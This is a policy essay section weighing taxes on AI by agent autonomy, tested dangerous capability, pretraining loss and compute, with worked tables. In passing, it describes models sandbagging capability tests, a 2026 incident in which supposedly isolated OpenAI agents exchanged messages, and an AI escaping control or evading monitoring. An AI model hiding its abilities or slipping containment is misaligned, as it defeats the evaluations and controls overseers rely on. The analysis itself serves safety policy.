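A third option is to charge for the freedom an agent has to act. The AI Act lists a model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use among the factors the Commission may consider, but it doesn't attach a number to either. For a tax, a natural unit is the unsupervised agent-hour, which is one agent working for one hour without a person checking it. The charge could be:

tax = rate × unsupervised agent-hours × permission weight

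The permission weight might be 0 for a model that only writes text, 0.1 for an agent confined to a test folder and 1 for an agent with passwords to a company's servers. Running two agents at once or doubling the length of the task would double the tax.

Judging by the Anthropic study, elapsed time is the most reliable of these quantities for a company to measure. In Claude Code, the company's programming agent, the median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The longest stretches have probably grown a great deal since, as Anthropic's newer models can work for days.

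Supervision is much harder to measure. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the tool calls in its API sample had a person involved in some way and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard. But Claude did the classifying, and staff who checked by hand found that it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. It also can't reliably link separate API requests into one session, so for most customers it doesn't know how long an agent has been running. It often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test. All the data comes from one company, which sells the agents.

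More autonomy also doesn't always mean more risk. Claude scored groups of similar actions on both, from 1 to 10. Agents that routinely checked whether computer systems were running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Agents that moved containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. A tax on unsupervised hours alone would charge the first group more, so the permission weight matters a lot. Somebody would have to set that weight for every kind of access, and companies would argue over each one.

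Companies could also cut their taxable hours without making anything safer. Anthropic sells a fast mode that produces output 2.5 times as quickly, which would cut the hours for the same work by up to 60%. Companies could also pay someone to click "continue" every few minutes. Requiring real approval for each action might not help either. Experienced Claude Code users let it run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But they also interrupted it in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so they may have been watching more closely. Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though its data gives some support.

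### Two services with the same number of tokens

Suppose two services use the same model, and each processes 30 billion tokens a month at $5 per million tokens, which comes to $150,000 per service. One is a homework helper that a million families pay for. Each pupil uses 30,000 tokens a month, and the model only writes answers. The other is a set of 500 agents that maintain a company's servers. Each agent works 600 hours a month with full access to the servers, and 50 engineers are responsible for the agents.

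The autonomy rate is based on an expected harm of $1 per agent-hour, assuming each hour has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing $10 million of damage to people outside the company. The inference row uses the same model size as the earlier inference estimate, which comes to 74 billion operations per token.

| Tax | Homework helper | Server agents |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, for a model already trained | $0 | $0 |
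| Casar's bill, 3% of revenue | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Irwin, Wu and Barez, 10% on final consumption | $15,000 | $0 |
| Inference compute, $1 per 10^18 operations | $2,220 | $2,220 |
| Users, 10 cents each | $100,000 | $5 |
| Autonomy, $1 per agent-hour with full access | $0 | $300,000 |

The taxes on volume either treat the two services alike or, with the business exemption, charge only the safer one. Raising the volume tax wouldn't help. Collecting $300,000 from the agents would take a tax of 200% of the price, which would also raise each family's cost for the homework helper from 15 cents a month to 45, though the helper does none of that harm.

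The autonomy tax charges the agents the right amount because the example sets its rate from the harm, but in practice nobody knows the chance of an accident per hour. Its main advantage is that a company can lower its bill by making its agents safer. If the company gave its agents access only to test copies of the servers, its bill would fall to $30,000 and outsiders would be safer. However, if each engineer approved ten agents every half hour during a 160-hour working month, and the tax office accepted that as supervision, the company would save $80,000 and might be no safer.

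The homework helper also carries risk. If one user in a million is a would-be attacker, an app with a million users has a 63% chance of having at least one, and the model behind it may know a lot of biology. The autonomy tax doesn't account for this risk, while the user tax charges for harmless users as well.

### Stolen, published and in-house models

Deployment taxes depend on someone reporting the model's use. A thief who copies a model's weights has no registered users or bills to report. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model privately. Irwin, Wu and Barez suggest an international registry of advanced chips to find companies that host their own models. This might work for a bank with its own data centre, but not for someone running a small model on a single computer. Mowshowitz adds that a tax office could hardly collect from an AI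 that had escaped human control, or act quickly enough to matter.

A tax on sales misses use inside the developer's own laboratory, which is probably the larger gap for now. Faivre and Cen warn that taxing API use alone could encourage other companies to develop AI internally as well. They suggest a per-unit tax on data-centre use, including the operator's own. A tax on inference compute designed this way would cover a laboratory's agents. It would even cover a stolen model running on rented chips, because the cloud company would owe the tax whoever the customer was. But the charge would be small enough for a thief to ignore, and every other user of the data centre would pay it too.

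An autonomy tax could also cover a company's own agents, but the bill would depend on what permissions the company believed they had. In the July 2026 break-in, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages over five days. If all of them had run throughout, they would have worked 144,000 agent-hours. OpenAI thought it had isolated them, so it would presumably have declared the permission weight of 0.1 and owed $14,400. Even the full rate of $144,000 would hardly have changed the plans of a company that size.

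A training-compute tax avoids most of these problems, because the developer pays before anyone can steal, publish or use the model. A model in use is also evidence that someone trained it, and Mowshowitz points out that an inspector can then ask whether anyone paid the tax. A deployment tax could also be collected up front, as a lump sum charged when a developer publishes a model's weights. But the tax office would have to guess how many hours strangers would run the model, and with what permissions, for as long as copies existed.

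## Taxing measured dangerous capability

Tests could replace some of the guesswork about a model's later use with evidence. The government would test each finished model for dangerous abilities and tax its developer according to the results. A developer would owe little for a harmless model, no matter how many operations its training took, but might owe a lot for a small biological model.

### How developers test for danger

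Companies already test their models to decide which safeguards to add. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the usual approach. Experts work out how an attack might unfold and which steps would stop most people. The company decides in advance which ability would make the model too risky without safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give significant help with a biological or chemical weapon to people who have only basic technical training.

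Question sets are the quickest check. LAB-Bench covers practical biology research, and WMDP covers knowledge that might be useful to someone planning an attack. If a new model scores consistently lower than an older one that the company judged safe, the company can usually stop testing there. If the new model is stronger, the company tests whether it can help someone overcome a particular obstacle, for instance by talking a beginner through laboratory procedures.

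The most demanding tests simulate much of an attack. Researchers ask beginners to carry out a safe imitation of the key steps, let only some of them use the model, and compare how many succeed. The difference is called the model's uplift. Of all the test results, it is the closest to what a tax should be based on, because it measures what the model adds to abilities people already have.

Uplift is also hard to measure precisely. Suppose 10 of 100 beginners succeed without the model and 20 of another 100 succeed with it. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 19.8 points. At $10 million per point, the tax would be $100 million, but the interval would correspond to taxes from $2 million to $198 million. Cutting the margin of error from about 10 points to 2 would take about 5,000 beginners in total instead of 200.

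### A schedule with one notch

Companies use test results mainly to see whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the simplest tax would jump at that threshold. Suppose a test scores models from 0 to 100, and the developer pays $20 million if the model scores below 50 and $200 million if it scores 50 or more. Suppose expected harm is $100 million at a score of 50 and doubles with every 5 additional points.

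| Score | Expected harm ($m) | Tax ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 20 |
| 49 | 87 | 20 |
| 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 52 | 132 | 200 |
| 60 | 400 | 200 |

A developer whose model would score 52 saves $180 million if the model scores 49 instead. The developer might lower the score honestly, by filtering text about pathogens out of the training data, and expected harm would fall by $45 million. But it would have reason to spend up to $180 million to achieve that $45 million reduction. If it lowered the score without removing the ability, expected harm wouldn't fall at all.

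A developer could get under a threshold of 50 by chance if it repeated the test and submitted only its lowest score. If repeated tests of one model typically vary by 2 points, a model with a true score of 52 scores below 50 about one time in six. With ten tests, the developer would have an 82% chance of getting at least one score below 50. The tax office could cut the chance of getting under the threshold to less than one in 1,000 by running all ten tests itself and averaging the scores.

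A smooth schedule that matched the tax to expected harm would remove the jump. Scoring 49 instead of 52 would then save $45 million in tax, the difference in expected harm. But to set that schedule, officials would have to know how much expected harm each extra point adds.

### Scores without a scale

Test scores can rank models, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure shows how much better one model is than another. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but the scores don't show that the first pupil is 50% better. Lewis writes about general capability, but the argument applies equally to tests of dangerous capability.

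The Epoch Capabilities Index is more sophisticated than an exam mark but has the same weakness. Epoch AI models a benchmark score like this:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a percentage. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below, so they are three units apart. Another S-shaped curve might fit the data just as well and give different distances. The scale's zero point is also arbitrary. Epoch AI first scored GPT-5 at 2.7, then changed the scale and scored it at 150.

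Both choices would change a tax bill. GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149, so a tax proportional to the score would be about 17% higher on o3. Subtracting the same number from every score would leave the models and their ranking unchanged, but it would change this gap. If Epoch AI subtracted 100, the tax on o3 would be 81% higher than the tax on GPT-4o. If it subtracted 120, the tax on o3 would be more than four times as high.

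Task length, the unit METR and AISI use, looks better because time has a true zero. But Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to METR's measure, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress combined.

A corrective tax would not need a scale of capability if officials could put a dollar figure on each test result. They might ask biosecurity experts how much a model that passes the laboratory threshold raises the chance of an attack, and base the charge on their estimate. The test would then only sort models into classes, and the rate would depend on the experts' judgement.

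### The tester's effort and the taxpayer's interest

Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's abilities. In AISI's hacking tests, one model could handle 40-minute tasks on a small token budget and 4-hour tasks on a budget 20 times as large. A tax of $1 million per minute of task length would come to $40 million or $240 million for the same model, depending on the token budget. The law would have to specify the budget, tools and prompts, and revise them as people learned to get more out of models.

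It would also have to settle which version of the model to test. A model that refuses to answer scores badly on a question set even if it knows the answers, so the Frontier Model Forum advises testers to distinguish refusal from inability. Testing without refusals shows what someone who stole the model's weights could get from it, while testing with refusals shows what an ordinary customer could get. A developer that guards its weights well could fairly ask for its model to be tested with refusals.

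A taxed developer would gain from any doubtful choice that lowers its model's score. It could press for a small testing budget or an easier test, or train the model to do badly on the test without removing the ability. The model itself may also hold back, which testers call sandbagging, and they can't tell from a low score alone whether it has happened. Sandbagging is already a problem for safety testing, and a tax would make it worse. Today, a company that suspects its model of sandbagging has good reason to investigate, because it needs to know what it is about to release. Under the schedule above, it would also have a reason not to investigate, because confirming the suspicion could cost it $180 million.

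Independent testers would help, but they need extensive access and may be unable to publish much of their evidence. In 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment of the company's research, saying the confidential information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the redacted material.

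A tax office could read such evidence in private, as it reads other trade secrets, but competitors and the public would have to trust that it had taxed each company fairly. The ambiguity of the evidence would be a bigger problem than its secrecy. METR wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain. An assessor can publish a conclusion with wide margins of error, but a tax bill has to state one amount, and a company could challenge that amount in court by citing the other interpretations.

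The tests may also be failing to keep up with the models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. That arrangement is voluntary, whereas a tax would require compulsory access and evaluators paid by someone other than the taxed company.

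### Pretraining loss as a common measure

Pretraining loss needs no beginners, experts or carefully written prompts. It is an average over the tokens of a text that the model hasn't seen:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a 40% probability would have a loss of 0.92. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as e^L, which here is 2.5, meaning the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

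On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed using this measure of loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree not to cross common limits, based on loss and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki argued that loss has remained a reliable gauge while benchmarks go stale within months, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*. Loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for more recent models, the range in which Pachocki says transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics began to appear. If calculated with natural logarithms, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and more than 45% for the correct token.

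Pachocki proposed a voluntary limit rather than a tax, but a tax on loss would use the same data and avoid one weakness of a tax on operations. When algorithms or training data improve, loss falls even if compute stays the same, so a tax on loss would rise. For this reason, a METR researcher whom thezvi quotes thinks loss is a much better guide than compute, though perhaps not exactly the right measure for slowing AI.

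Companies would first have to measure loss on the same text, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't do. Larsen and colleagues of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. Ivanov has done something similar for 19 open reasoning models, using web text, code and other material that appeared after the developers collected their training data. The choice of text made little difference to the main result.

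Ivanov's formula predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and release date, with an R² of 0.90. Among the thirteen open models from 2024, compute gave an R² of only 0.34. The comparison favors loss, because Ivanov's models span 18 months and range from 8 billion to a trillion weights, and the formula also uses the date. Still, loss probably tracks general capability better than compute does, though it may not track danger better. At a fixed loss, the predicted score rose by 6.9 points a year, so a tax on loss would need a yearly adjustment.

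### Where loss and capability part

In his December reply to Pachocki, Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks of using it as a limit. His evidence came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, as Faisal reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss on Anthropic's scale but scored 130, 133 and 140 on its version of the capability index. The table shows a larger gap for OpenAI's models. Its last column adds an invented tax of $1 million for every 0.001 by which loss falls below 0.95.

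| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score | Tax ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | About 47 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | About 47 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | About 47 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | About 74 |

OpenAI would have owed over 50% more for GPT-4.5 than for o3, the more capable model, and it would have owed nothing for the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound, so a model with a higher loss may be more capable than it looks.

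The second drawback he identifies is that loss is easy to manipulate. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports his view that developers could change training in a way that raises the loss without making the model worse, at almost no cost. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing it, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but a subtler one would need to add only 0.15 to the loss to make a model with a loss of 0.76 look like GPT-4.

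Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a company has an honest reason to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to split text differently. They hope to amend a voluntary standard as such cases arise. A tax would turn each case into a dispute about money, and the developer could rely on the wording of a law written before the change.

The third drawback Kaplan gives is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries more risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards, and says it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A tax on loss would push developers the same way, because they could improve a model through reinforcement learning without paying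 more tax. A tax on all training compute would at least count the operations used in reinforcement learning.

Ivanov's data suggests that freezing loss would at most halve the pace of progress, if the pattern in open models holds elsewhere. A real limit might slow progress less, because developers would have a strong incentive to shift more effort to the later stages.

Larsen and colleagues still support Pachocki's limits, even if that simply means not training models to a lower loss for the next few months. They accept that loss doesn't reflect later training, and think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. They therefore consider the proposal incomplete but not harmful, since companies that had agreed on one limit could add others. They also point out that Pachocki hadn't said who would decide whether a company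 had complied.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's capability after all training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place outside auditors inside companies to check the figures for unreleased models. These measures would cover more of the danger than loss does, but each has the difficulties of the tests above. To combine them into one tax, officials would have to decide how many points of capability to tax the same as one successful evasion.

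### Compute first, tests second

The simplest combination uses compute to decide who must take the tests, as Heim and Koessler recommend for regulation. It would spare small developers from trials that need hundreds of beginners, and developers of models below the threshold would pay a small charge per operation or nothing. Kaplan's floor suggests adding a second trigger, so that a developer would have to submit its model if training used more than a set number of operations or brought the loss down to an agreed level. That would catch some efficient frontier models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A high loss couldn't excuse a developer from testing, because it is weak evidence that a model isn't dangerous. Biological models would need a separate trigger based on their training data.

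A compute tax with a refund would work like a deposit on a bottle. The buyer pays as if the bottle will end up as litter and gets the money back by returning it. Don Fullerton and Ann Wolverton, in *The Case for a Two-Part Instrument* (1997), showed that combining a tax with a refund can have the same effect as taxing waste directly, even when nobody can measure the waste. The government taxes everyone on the presumption that they pollute, then pays a subsidy to those who use a clean method. Clean firms want inspectors to see what they have done, whereas polluters have every reason to hide their waste.

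Gunnar Eskeland's *A Presumptive Pigovian Tax* (1994) combined a proxy tax with regulation, using Mexico City's traffic as its case. Officials couldn't meter each car's exhaust, but they could require cleaner cars, which reduced the pollution from each litre of petrol, and tax petrol, which reduced the number of litres burned. In AI, required safeguards would reduce the danger per operation, and a compute tax would restrain the number of operations.

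The next table applies the refund to two models, each trained with 10^26 operations. One has an expected harm of $400 million and the other $50 million. The presumptive tax is $4 per 10^18 operations, or $400 million per model, and the office returns $350 million to a developer whose model is classified as low-risk. The table shows average payments.

| Policy | Dangerous model ($m) | Safer model ($m) |
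|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 400 | 50 |
| Uniform compute tax at the average harm | 225 | 225 |
| Refund, perfect test | 400 | 50 |
| Refund, dangerous model passes 10% of the time, safer model 80% | 365 | 120 |
| Refund, dangerous model passes 50% of the time, safer model 80% | 225 | 120 |

Even a poor test improves on the uniform tax in this example. When the dangerous model passes half the time, its developer pays as much on average as it would under the uniform tax, and the other developer pays much less. If both models passed equally often, the refund would only lower the tax for both developers.

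In the table, the office refunds developers for passing a test, which would revive the incentive to score low. A safer refund would reward precautions that an inspector can check directly, such as removing pathogen data before training or guarding the weights against theft. It could also have rewarded OpenAI for giving each agent its own software repository in July 2026. Precautions that people can easily undo, such as trained refusals, should earn no refund once the weights are public.

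Testers may discover an ability months after a model's release, so the office could hold back part of the refund until the model had been in use for a while. If it kept the whole $350 million for two years, a developer that borrows at 8% would pay about $58 million in interest. The office would have to cover that interest or accept that the tax would cost even the safest developers something.
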